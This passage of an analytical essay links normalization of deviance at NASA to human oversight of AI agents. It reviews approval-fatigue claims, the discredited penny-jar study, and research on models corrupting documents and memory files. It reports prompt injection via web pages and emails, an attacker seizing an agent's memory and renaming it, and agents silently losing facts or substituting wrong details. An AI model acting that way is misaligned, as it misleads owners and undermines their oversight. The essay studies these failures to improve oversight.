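Thiokol also had direct evidence that cold affected the rings. In tests it reported in June 1985, engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, roughly as the joint would open at ignition. At 100 °F the ring kept touching the metal. At 75 °F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 °F it had not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes.

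An owner could make the same mistake with an agent by reading only the cases that went wrong. Suppose the agent sent five bad emails to five clients about different subjects. The owner might see no pattern until she also looked at the emails that caused no trouble and found that almost all of them were replies, while the bad ones had started new conversations.

### A trend that people could see

Better detection alone would probably not have prevented the accident. Engineers took the recovered boosters apart and measured the erosion to a thousandth of an inch. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering that a similar failure in a field joint could destroy a shuttle and kill people. NASA already had the kind of record that someone worried about missed edits might recommend, but people misjudged the trend it showed.

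This is less true of the most senior managers. According to the Presidential Commission, the people who approved the launch did not know the recent history of the joints, or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed flying after their managers had withdrawn the objection. Nobody had told them about the launch constraint or the six waivers. The Commission thought they were highly unlikely to have launched if they had known everything. It also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the telephone conference. Yet in August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall had given NASA headquarters a detailed briefing on every known case, which concluded that it was safe to continue flying. Better reporting might have stopped the launch, but the people at headquarters who heard that briefing let the flights continue.

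Critics of Vaughan say she gives too little weight to pressure from managers. She argues that managers did not knowingly break the rules to meet the schedule, because the schedule had long since shaped what everyone considered an acceptable risk. Some of the testimony fits the critics' view better. Two NASA managers said officials had approved the March 1983 waiver so that a flight the following week could go ahead, though the official who signed it denied any connection. In December 1985 Thiokol formally proposed closing the O-ring problem while its engineers were still working on a solution. When the Presidential Commission asked the engineer Brian Russell why, he said it was "because I was asked to do it."

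The night before the launch is also hard to explain by shared habits of thought. Engineers who had accepted the damage for years were no longer willing to accept it in such cold weather, and they called for a delay. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, recounts that Thiokol's executives and Marshall's project managers overruled them. Vaughan's mechanism better explains the years from 1981 to 1985, when even worried engineers could find a technical reason to keep flying.

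In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit its left wing, and on 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth. The accident board drew an explicit parallel with Challenger. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow foam strikes, but foam had hit the shuttle on many flights that landed safely, and NASA had come to treat the strikes mainly as a matter for repair between flights. Detection mattered more in this case, because engineers knew that the foam had struck but not how badly it had damaged the wing. They asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, and managers did not obtain them.

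### Claims about people who oversee AI agents

Several people have recently applied Vaughan's term to AI. They use it both for organizations that accept a known risk and for individuals who stop paying attention, although the two need different remedies.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the term "normalization of deviance" to AI in December 2025, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog, Embrace The Red. He uses it to mean a gradual over-reliance on language models' output, especially in agents. Models do not follow instructions consistently, and an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads. Companies let agents act on these pages and emails anyway, and usually nothing goes wrong. Willison (2025), in a piece with the same title, quotes Rehberger's conclusion that organizations treat a lack of successful attacks as proof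 that their systems are secure.

Rehberger is right to call this a mistake, and it is the same one as trusting a seal because the shuttle came back. His evidence that the AI industry is making it includes warnings from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about weaknesses in their own products. These warnings show that companies release products with known risks, but not that their standards have slipped over time. A company that accepted the risk from the first day took a gamble, perhaps a bad one, but its standards have not drifted. Showing drift would require the company's earlier rules and a dated list of exceptions to them, like the record of the O-rings.

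In The Register's June 2026 interview *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, says individuals get worse at reviewing when they have to approve an agent's actions one after another. They do a good job at first, he says, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to emergency-room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but eventually miss a real emergency after weeks of false alarms.

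The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* covers the same interview and gives no error rates, number of approvals or period over which performance falls. The claim is plausible, and Brandwine has long experience in security, but it remains an assertion. His employer also stands to gain if customers accept agents that need fewer approvals. Amazon's alternative is to limit what each agent can do, log its actions under its own identity and hold the person who deployed it responsible for the results.

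Brandwine connects this with normalization of deviance, the subject of a talk he gave in 2017. But NASA's engineers noticed the damage and accepted it, whereas a nurse who no longer notices an alarm might be helped by a better one. The two failures can also occur together. If everyone on a team approves requests without reading them, and everyone knows it, the team has accepted a departure from its own procedure.

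His claim is also narrower than the headlines suggest. DEV Community quotes him describing a person inside a "tight loop" who makes such decisions repeatedly. Someone who reads an agent's notes once a month is in a different position, and may forget last month's file before growing tired of it.

A few months earlier, Amazon itself had introduced extra reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The reviews followed a series of failures of the company's shopping website, which *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in March 2026. At least one failure involved bad advice that an AI agent had taken from an old internal wiki. The extra reviews are compatible with Brandwine's view, because they have experts examine occasional important changes rather than approve a stream of small ones. Nobody has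 published figures on whether the reviews caught more errors.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more work a machine takes over, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same of people who supervise agents. Supervisors also have to approve so many requests that they stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue.

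The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment, so it relies on other work for support. Its evidence for approval fatigue is a post by Anthropic, an anonymous website, a working paper and a 2013 study of boredom among people supervising several drones. Its evidence that people lose skills is more substantial and includes an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. But a doctor who gets worse at finding growths without help has lost a skill, which is different from approving things carelessly. The paper also cites research on experienced programmers, who tended to assume that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts could let errors through, but programmers may have used them from the start, so they are not evidence of decay.

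Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop as a risk, though they do not claim to have observed it. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to write summaries that are easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks her to authorize actions in a plan already under way. This is a reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but only measurements over time could show how well people adapt.

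Some of their proposals would produce those measurements. An organization could record whether reviewers spend less time on each request while approving just as many. That alone would be ambiguous, because reviewers might have become faster through practice or the agent might have improved. Planting known errors in an agent's output would be a better test, since a reviewer who misses them is no longer checking well enough. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

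The proposal to keep the reviewer's job separate from the job of anyone who benefits from approval fits the NASA case better than planting errors does. Planted errors would not have exposed the problem there, because the engineers would have found them, measured them and perhaps declared them acceptable. Mulloy had ultimate responsibility for getting the boosters ready to launch, and he could also waive the ban on launching them. An owner who is tired of her agent's questions has a similar conflict when she decides whether it may stop asking. She could have a colleague approve any loosening of the rule, and agree with him in advance on what would make them tighten it again.

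## The penny-jar experiment on gradual cheating and its failed replication

A colleague who has to approve every change to an agent's rules may still approve changes they should reject if each one goes only slightly further than the last. Gino and Bazerman (2009) tested nearly the same idea in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*. They imagined an accountant who audits a large client. If the client's accounts are honest for three years and break the law in the fourth, she will probably object. If the accounts get slightly worse every year, Gino and Bazerman thought she was much less likely to refuse to sign in the fourth year, even if that year's accounts were the same in both cases. Their four experiments seemed to confirm this, but Bazerman no longer stands by the results.

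### Sixteen jars of pennies

In Study 1, 76 people, most of them students, looked at photographs of a jar of pennies on a computer screen. They began with three practice jars, labelled with the true amounts, because people tend to guess too low. They then estimated the contents of 16 jars. In the next phase, they saw 16 photographs with an estimate under each one, and had to approve or reject each estimate. To approve an estimate, they clicked a button that signed a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%.

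The jar in this phase always held about $10, and the experimenters had written all the estimates, though participants thought some might come from other participants. For half the group, the estimates were correct for ten rounds and jumped to about $14 in round 11. For the other half, they climbed by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in round 11. Both halves saw the same estimates from then on, so Gino and Bazerman compared the two halves' approvals in rounds 11 to 16.

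Approvers had a reason to be lenient, because they earned 4% of every estimate they approved and nothing for those they rejected. The computer checked a random tenth of the estimates, and an approver lost $5 if one they had approved was more than 10% off. Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents, and the average penalty for approving one that far off was 50 cents, so an approver who knew the estimate was false could still expect to gain 6 cents. Gino and Bazerman wanted these incentives to resemble those of auditors, who gain by pleasing their clients but risk a heavy penalty.

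People who had watched the estimates climb approved 52% of the $14 estimates, compared with 24% for people who had seen the sudden jump. The gap appeared in every round. In round 11 the rates were 26% and 3%, and by round 16 they had risen to 61% and 37%.

### Whether the approvers were fooled

The approvers in Study 1 may have believed the inflated estimates, or they may have signed them for the money. The three later studies were designed to test which explanation was correct.

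| Study | People | How approvers earned money | Approved after a gradual climb | Approved after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | A share of each approved estimate, with a possible penalty | 52% | 24% |
| 2 (rounds 11 and 12 only) | 74 | As in Study 1 | 43% | 12% |
| 3, first half | 73 | As in Study 1 | 56% | 32% |
| 3, second half | 75 | A fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct decision | 19% | 3% |

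In Study 2, participants stopped approving after round 12 and estimated the last four jars themselves. They were paid only for estimates within 10% of the true amount. Those who had seen the gradual climb guessed $11.14 on average, and the others guessed $10.23. Gino and Bazerman concluded that the climb had distorted people's judgement but had not convinced them that the jars held $14. We can't tell this from an average, because a few people might have believed something close to $14 while the rest still thought the jar held $10.

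Study 3 added two indirect measures of awareness. Approvers who had seen the climb decided faster than those who had seen a sudden jump (5.6 seconds on average, compared with 7.4). When asked to complete word fragments such as FR_ _ _, which could become "fraud" or "fruit", they also produced fewer words related to misconduct (0.96 out of 12, compared with 1.34). Gino and Bazerman took both results as signs that people had approved the estimates partly without realizing that anything was wrong. But a sudden jump could also make people pause and think of cheating, which would produce the same differences even if those who saw the climb knew that the estimates were inflated.

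Study 4 is the best evidence that some people were fooled, because approvers gained nothing by signing a false estimate. Its approvers were also the participants most like a reviewer who wants to get the answer right. But the study gives little support to the claim that reviewers usually miss gradual change, since approvers rejected 81% of the inflated estimates even after the estimates had climbed slowly. Gino and Bazerman accepted that their experiments could not distinguish people who failed to notice a change from people who noticed it but did not see it as cheating.

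### Small steps or repeated exposure

Another weakness of the design is that approvers in the gradual condition may have become more lenient because they had seen so many bad estimates, whether or not the estimates had risen in small steps. The estimates they saw were already more than 10% too high in round 4, when the jar held $10.01 and the estimate was $11.21. By round 11 they had seen seven estimates that they should have rejected, while the other approvers had seen none.

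The other group's behaviour makes this plausible, because its approvals rose from 3% to 37% in six rounds even though the estimates stayed at $14. Gino and Bazerman suggested that people might adapt to cheating they had at first rejected, or begin to doubt their own judgement. None of the four studies had a third group whose estimates jumped to $14 in round 4, which would have shown how much of the effect came from repetition.

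In the gradual condition, approvals jumped from 26% in round 11 to 61% in round 12, although the estimate only changed from $14.02 to $14.01. Almost the same jump occurred in Study 2, and it is hard to explain under any theory. Gino and Bazerman suggested that approvers might have become less sensitive as the violations continued, but these approvers had been seeing violations since round 4, so this doesn't easily explain a sudden jump in round 12. Perhaps the jar looked emptier in the photograph for round 11. The original data and pictures might settle the question.

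### What Bazerman says now

In the Many Co-Authors project, people who wrote papers with Gino report where the data came from. The project's page on the penny-jar paper states that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies. Bazerman, her only co-author, had no access to the raw data and lacks what he would need to reproduce the published results.

In a statement on the same page, dated 25 February 2025, Bazerman writes that he took part in a direct replication of "a representative study" from the paper and that the replication did not confirm the original results. He says he has lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stands by them.

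In his statement, he does not say which study the team repeated, how many people took part or what they did. The sample size matters because a small replication could cast serious doubt on the published figures while leaving room for a weaker effect. A repeat of Study 1 with another 76 people would detect a true effect as large as the published one about 96% of the time, but it would miss an effect half that size more than half the time.

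The penny-jar replication is easy to confuse with *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* (Li, Moore and colleagues, 2025), which repeated a study from a different paper, about how people judge unethical behaviour. Bazerman was on that replication team too, and he has also withdrawn his support for the 2010 paper. The sample and results of the 2025 replication don't apply to the penny-jar replication.

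In 2023, Data Colada, a blog about research methods, published evidence of fraud in four of Gino's other papers. All four have since been retracted, and Harvard dismissed her after a long investigation. The blog's *Data Falsificada #5* (2026) recounts these events and presents evidence of fraud in a fifth paper, from 2011. According to *The Fraudulent Science of Success* (2025), Harvard Business School's internal report found that she had committed research misconduct in the four papers, and she has steadfastly denied any wrongdoing.

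The penny-jar paper is not one of the five. Data Colada wrote in 2023 that they believed many more of her papers contained fabricated data, but that general suspicion is not evidence about this particular paper. The failed replication is reason enough not to rely on the penny-jar experiment, regardless of the doubts about her other work.

### Gradual change in people's own cheating

Welsh and colleagues (2015) found in *The Slippery Slope* that people cheat more themselves when the temptation grows slowly. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 students solved mathematics problems for small cash prizes. One group could earn $2.50 for each correct answer in every round. A second group could earn nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 an answer in the third. A third group started at $0.25 an answer and could earn more in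 each round.

Across four studies, Welsh and colleagues found that people cheated more when the temptation increased gradually than when a large one arrived suddenly. They attribute this to moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their behaviour is acceptable. A small offence is easy to justify, and people can then use the same justification for a slightly bigger one. The effect was weaker when the researchers prompted people to be vigilant about avoiding mistakes. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) likewise reports that gradual change made people more likely to start cheating continuously.

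Köbis and colleagues (2017), in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, found the opposite for bribery. In four experiments, people were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when they could do so straight away than after committing minor ones. The payoffs were the same either way, and differences in how people evaluated the acts did not explain the result.

The two findings may be compatible. A student who overstates a score by one more point goes only slightly further than before, so the same excuse still covers it. A large bribe may feel like a separate decision, and someone who takes it in one step has to justify it only once. Neither paper tested this explanation on the other's task, so it is a guess. Still, the results show that gradual change has no single effect on dishonesty, even among studies of people's own behaviour.

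Neither result can replace the penny-jar study as evidence about reviewers, because a person who cheats knows what she did in the previous round and why, while a reviewer sees only the text that someone else has changed. The work on cheating is more relevant to an owner who keeps relaxing her own rule because the agent's questions annoy her, since she has to justify each exception to herself, much as the students did.

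### An approval experiment with text

It is still plausible that people will approve a series of small changes when they would reject the same change in one step, but the evidence is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. The space shuttle engineers accepted growing damage over several years, but we can't tell whether the slow pace made the difference because there is no comparison group that saw all the damage at once. The people who got used to unusual weather did not have to approve anything, so their case doesn't directly test the idea.

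The failed replication is not evidence that reviewers are safe from gradual change either. The approvers could look at the jar in every round, and the statement they signed included the 10% limit. Someone who reads an agent's self-description without the original beside it has no such check, so gradual changes might mislead her even though they did not mislead the approvers.

An experiment on text would need to measure approval as well as memory. Participants could review for an owner whose written policy requires her agent to ask before acting outside its workspace. They would read the policy once, then review the agent's self-description ten times, a few days apart, and approve it or send it back each time. The researchers would pay them for each decision that fitted the policy, as in Study 4, so that nobody gained by being lenient.

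One group would see the permission rule change at each review from the second to the sixth, following the five revisions in the invented example, and then stay at the last wording. A second group would see the original rule until the sixth review, when the last wording would replace it in one step. A third would see the last wording from the second review onward. If the first group approved the final rule more often than the second but no more often than the third, repeated exposure would be enough to explain the leniency. If the first group approved it more often than both, the small steps would have an effect beyond that of repeated exposure.

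The groups would have to be much larger than those in the penny-jar studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 30% and 20%, the researchers would need about 290 people in each group. They should also publish the raw data, so that others can check the result without relying on one person's files.

At the end, everyone would write down the owner's policy from memory and say whether the current rule complied with it. Their answers would show which reviewers' baseline had shifted and which reviewers knew the rule broke the policy but approved it anyway. The researchers could also keep the policy on screen throughout for half of each group, to test whether having the original text in view removes the effect of gradual change.

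## Documents that language models rewrite many times

The five revisions in the invented example are small because a person wrote them that way. A language model that maintains a file may rewrite the whole text each time, and its changes need not be small or all in the same direction. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured what happens to documents that models edit repeatedly.

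DELEGATE-52 tests models on 52 kinds of professional document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and crystallography files. The researchers paired each task with an instruction that reverses it, so they didn't have to write a correct answer for every edit. In one task, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in content is an error.

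The researchers ran ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 interactions, starting each one from the previous one's output. Most documents had fewer than ten tasks, so some tasks came up more than once. After each round trip, software compared the result with the original, using a different scoring method for each kind of document. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score, and tips make up the remaining 20%. Writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing the amount to 800 g lowers it.

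Every model damaged the documents, and the average final score across all 19 was about 50%. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, finished at 80.9%, 73.1% and 71.5%, an average loss of about 25%. Python code was the exception, since 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Laban and colleagues count a model as ready for a domain if it scores at least 98% after 20 interactions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in only 11 of the 52 domains. In a separate analysis of GPT 5.2, ordinary prose, which makes up most of agents' notes, degraded somewhat more than repetitive, structured text.

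### Early and late losses

Claude 4.6 Opus scored 94.2% after its first round trip. If it had lost the same proportion of the remaining content every time, its score after *n* round trips would have been 0.942ⁿ.

| Interactions | Measured score | Score if the first loss had repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 6 | 86.8% | 83.6% |
| 10 | 79.5% | 74.2% |
| 14 | 76.3% | 65.8% |
| 20 | 73.1% | 55.0% |

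The losses slowed, probably in part because the tasks repeated. When GPT 5.4 repeated a single task and its reverse ten times, it finished at 87.1%, compared with 66.9% when the tasks varied. A model apparently does most of its damage the first few times it makes a new kind of edit.

Averaging could also produce this pattern. Suppose half the documents lost 11.6% of their remaining content in every round trip and the other half lost nothing. The documents would still keep an average of 94.2% of their content after the first round trip, but about 65% after the tenth, because the intact documents would make up a growing share of the remaining content.

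Early scores also poorly predicted which model would do better later. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but finished at 48.3% and 64.1%. An owner who tries out an agent's memory for a week therefore learns little about how good its notes will be after six months. The damage doesn't seem to level off. In a longer run of 100 interactions, GPT 5.4 fell to 58.7%.

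### A few large errors

Average scores declined smoothly, but most of the damage to individual documents came in sudden, large drops. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure. For each of the 19 models, these failures accounted for 81% to 97% of the damage. For Claude 4.6 Opus, the share was 86%, although half of its runs had no critical failures. The stronger models made about as many small errors as the weaker ones, but their critical failures came later and less often.

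Checking a few rewrites at random works well only if every rewrite does a similar amount of damage. If one rewrite in ten did nearly all of it, a reviewer who examined two out of ten at random would miss the bad one 80% of the time. She would do better to have software flag any rewrite that changes an unusual amount of text.

Counting entries, as OpenClaw's nightly check does, would catch only some of these failures. Missing content accounted for 70–73% of the damage in the weakest models, but only 22–27% in the two Claude models. The rest came from incorrect content. The researchers inferred this split from the number of elements in each document, so an entry that a model replaced with an invented one counts as wrong rather than missing. A file can therefore keep the same length and number of entries while its contents become unreliable.

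Small errors still matter, because the scores depend more on how much content changed than on how important it was. Claude 4.6 Opus lost about 4 points per run in drops too small to count as critical. Replacing "unless" with "if" in one rule of a long file would probably cause one of these small drops, but it could change what an agent is allowed to do. The test results also don't suggest that errors push a document in one direction. They accumulate, but a ledger with three wrong amounts has not drifted as the permission rule did.

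### Why a damaged document reads well

A language model writes fluently even when the content is wrong. If it omits an entry, there is no visible gap, and if it changes an amount, the new figure looks as plausible as the old one. A reader without the original can spot the error only if it contradicts something else she knows. Polished prose may also make her less inclined to check, as with the people who approved AI-written paragraphs that misstated their opinions. None of the readers in those experiments saw the DELEGATE-52 documents, so nobody knows how many of these errors a person would catch.

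Software that compares the general meaning of two texts also has trouble detecting these errors. Laban and colleagues compared several such methods with the specialized scores on nearly 10,000 results. The best was GPT 5.4, which rated how closely each result matched the original. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with the specialized scores, but only 0.47 when the two texts were of similar length. Methods that convert each text into a vector did worse, and tended to give damaged documents high marks because they looked much like the originals. Lam and colleagues propose using such vectors to measure drift in agents' memory, but a low drift score would be weak evidence that the memory was intact. The specialized scores can also miss errors, and a method that caught those errors would look less accurate than it was.

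### Tools, file length and the limits of round trips

In the main test, the models had to output every document in full, whereas agents can usually edit files with tools. The researchers therefore gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, even though tools can let a model change one line without rewriting the others. Their scores fell by an average of 6 points, and GPT 5.4's fell from 71.5% to 68.3%.

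In the Hacker News discussion of *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, Simon Willison objects that tools which read and write whole files still make the model reproduce the entire text. He has a point, especially about the older models. GPT 4.1 made only 10% of its edits by running code alone, which would have let it change part of a file, and its score fell by about 9 points when it had tools. GPT 5.4 made 45% of its edits that way, and its score fell by about 3 points. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their setup was basic. The result is weak evidence about agents with a good tool for replacing individual lines.

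Longer documents fared much worse. In an experiment with five kinds of document, GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and 59.9% on documents ten times as long. A one-page self-description is therefore probably safer than a memory file that has been growing for months. Irrelevant files in the model's input also lowered its score, and the effect grew gradually. Removing them raised the score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 points after twenty.

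The round-trip method cannot show whether an error arose in the original edit or in its reversal. The researchers also required every task to change existing content, whereas an agent updating its notes may only need to add a line, so the 25% loss does not predict how much a typical memory file would lose. But the scores may also be too high, because in about one step in six the models carried out only part of the instruction, which made it easier to reverse. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a response to discussion of the paper, presents the work as a controlled test of how well models preserve information.

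Newer models may well do better, since GPT 4o finished at 14.7% and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, finished at 71.5%. A more basic limitation for studying agents' notes is that the method can't test summarizing, because nobody can recover a full text from its summary.

### Notes that a model keeps condensing

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied agents that condense their experience into written lessons. In their clearest experiment, they took 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 without notes. The researchers then showed it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its notes after each. After ten rounds of this, with the notes in front of it, the model solved only about half of the same puzzles. (The paper's abstract gives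 54% as the failure rate, but the main text gives it as the success rate.)

GPT-5.4 still solved every puzzle when it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once. It had the same solutions when it updated its notes repeatedly, so the repeated updating must have caused the damage.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with 33 puzzles that the model could solve without notes, though not on every attempt. Average accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one pass of updating and 38.5% after ten. The fall from the first pass to the tenth is more convincing than the fall from the score without notes, which is probably a little too high because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had solved that way.

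One cause was that lessons lost the conditions under which they applied. In a simulated household, notes about one task misled the agent on a similar task that differed only in whether an object had to be cleaned first. In the same way, a permission that covers one client could become a general one. Condensing can also make a rule stricter. If "ask before sending emails, except replies" loses its exception, the agent has to ask before sending replies too.

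The researchers also varied what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its notes. After 400 steps, it solved 43.2% of the puzzles if it could edit old entries, and 64.0% if it could add and delete entries but not edit them. With the original, uncondensed records, it solved 76.6%. Zhang and colleagues call editing in place the most damaging step, but its effect was only slightly larger than that of showing the model its old notes while it wrote new ones. Among versions that could only add entries, hiding the old notes raised the score from 50.0% to 70.0%.

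Four newer models, which had full control over their notes, also improved at first and then got worse. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of the puzzles without notes, reached 80% with them and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%. These declines are weaker evidence than they appear, because the peak is the best of several noisy measurements and some decline afterwards is expected. If the test had 50 puzzles, as the scores suggest, a fall of 10 points is only five puzzles.

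### Facts that nobody mentions again

Solving puzzles tests the accuracy of notes only indirectly. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) examines the notes directly. Its benchmark, AgingBench, plants facts, such as a user's budget or a project decision, in 50 sessions of generated conversation. Software then checks which facts remain in the agent's memory. The table shows the share of facts missing at the end for three kinds of memory that a model writes and later reads in full.

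| Kind of memory | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes the model manages itself | 76% | 9% | 17% | 1% |
| Summary | 88% | 56% | 22% | 60% |
| Consolidated memory | 88% | 97% | 30% | 88% |

The newer models lost very little from notes they managed themselves, which is the most encouraging result in the three studies for people whose agents keep a memory file. But newer models did not always do better when the system made them repeatedly rewrite their memory to fit a limited space. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost far more from summaries and consolidated memories than the older Haiku 4.5 did.

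Consolidated memories tended to keep the latest value of facts that changed and lose the facts that stayed the same. A rule that an owner sets on the first day and never mentions again is a fact that stays the same, so it would be safer kept in the owner's original wording in a separate file that routine condensing doesn't change.

An agent's behaviour may not reveal that its memory has lost a fact. When Zhu and colleagues asked agents to do tasks that depended on a remembered fact, such as writing an email to "my gym", most of the failed replies still looked complete. They left the detail out, put in a placeholder or used a detail that belonged to something else. Only a minority of the failed replies asked the user. Simple systems that stored and searched the whole conversation lost no facts, but they gave outdated answers for more than half of the facts that had changed. A reviewer could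 still find the correct version in the stored conversation.

Changing the model can also damage notes that had been stable. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that maintained the memory after 30 sessions and compared the result with a run that kept the original model. Most systems that searched stored records were barely affected, but in the worst case, a consolidated memory lost a further 64% of the planted facts after a switch between the two Claude models. An owner should save a copy of her agent's notes before upgrading its model and compare that copy with the notes after the new model has rewritten them, even if they have hardly changed for months.

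## Agents that rewrite their own self-descriptions

The models in those experiments rewrote files because researchers told them to. An agent in everyday use can also decide for itself when to edit its notes and its self-description. Researchers have started to record these edits in real agents and in simulations, but they have mostly studied the agents, not the people who would have to check the edits.

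*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study from Northeastern University, describes in detail six OpenClaw agents that ran around the clock on separate virtual machines, with email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The agents could change any file in their workspaces, including AGENTS.md, which holds their operating instructions.

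### 707 edits in 22 days

Bau Lab's *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), an online dashboard from the research group behind the study, covers three of the agents (Ash, Doug and Mira) over 22 days in February 2026. In 335 sessions, the agents made 707 edits to Markdown files, including 71 to MEMORY.md. That is about 11 edits a day for each agent, about one of them to MEMORY.md. At this rate, an owner who checked one agent once a month would have about 320 edits to review, including about 32 to MEMORY.md.

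These totals show how much the agents wrote, not how far they drifted. Many edits were to essays, daily logs and task lists, and the totals don't separate edits that changed a rule from those that didn't. It is also unclear whose idea the edits were. According to the dashboard, no researcher prompted the agents' long essays. But Shapira and colleagues report that people initiated most of the agents' actions, and that the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own.

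Reading the current files takes much less time than reading every edit. By default, OpenClaw loads at most 20,000 characters of each file, or roughly 3,300 words. At 240 words a minute, an owner could read a MEMORY.md of that length in about 14 minutes. Reading 32 versions of it would take more than seven hours, so she would have to pick a few versions or have software show her the differences.

A reviewer might look only at the days when something went wrong. For these agents, that would have left out almost 90% of the edits, because only 77 of the 707 were made in sessions linked to the incidents in the paper.

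One file can also determine whether the agent reads another. Shapira and colleagues infer that an OpenClaw agent reads its daily notes because of an instruction in AGENTS.md, not because the software loads them. An edit to AGENTS.md could therefore stop an agent from using notes that are still intact. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* gives the same explanation for SOUL.md and MEMORY.md, although according to OpenClaw's documentation the software loads both. To find out which text shaped an agent's behaviour, a reviewer may have to look at what the model received.

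Memory between sessions was fairly unreliable. One researcher spent 40 minutes getting the agent Ash to repair its email. When he asked about the conversation eight hours later, Ash said it had no memory of it and relied on a transcript he supplied. Either the conversation was never saved to Ash's notes, or Ash failed to find it there.

### One memory file during an attack

The dashboard includes three full versions of Ash's MEMORY.md, one from 4 February and two from an attack on 11 February, which the paper classes as a case of someone posing as the agent's owner. The two versions from the attacker's session are ten minutes apart, and by the later one the agent's name is "Amber" and the attacker still controls the memory. Ash got its old name back in a separate session, but the dashboard has no record of a full rewrite of MEMORY.md from that session.

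This was a sudden takeover rather than drift, and an owner who knew her agent as Ash would be unlikely to miss the new name. But the case shows how a file's history can mislead. The last two versions both come from the attack, so comparing them would not reveal the takeover, but comparing either with the 4 February version would. Someone who had only these three versions would also conclude that the agent was still called Amber.

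### A simulation that keeps the original profile

*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation built to measure how agents revise their self-descriptions. Twenty-five agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, live on a 50-by-50 grid and die if they run out of water. Each begins with a profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The characters range from deeply helpful to ruthless. The software keeps one copy of the profile fixed and gives the agent another to edit.

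Each agent rates the importance of every new memory from 1 to 10 and can edit its profile only when the ratings add up to a set threshold. The model then reviews the original profile, the current one and some important memories, and either revises the profile or leaves it unchanged. The simulation also saves the current profile at regular intervals, so the record doesn't depend on when an agent makes a change.

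Ng and colleagues tried three thresholds, with one run of 40 time steps for each.

| Importance needed before an agent could revise | Agents that revised, out of 25 | Average time step of the first revision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 |

Agents revised their profiles earlier and more often when they had more opportunities. But only eight of the 75 agents made any revisions, and each made only one, so these runs were too short to show drift.

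An earlier pilot had nine runs of up to 300 steps, with three levels of water scarcity. In one run, a self-interested character called Hale revised its profile five times and eventually described itself as "capable of self-deception". Across the pilot, agents added 111 moral boundaries, including 27 about self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

These agents mostly added boundaries, whereas the agent in the invented example gradually loosened one. In the three pilot runs for which Ng and colleagues give a breakdown, no group of characters ended with fewer boundaries than it started with. However, a longer list is not necessarily stricter. In one run, the ruthless characters gained nine boundaries overall, but after the researchers merged close paraphrases and sorted the rest, they found a net gain of one boundary that protects other people.

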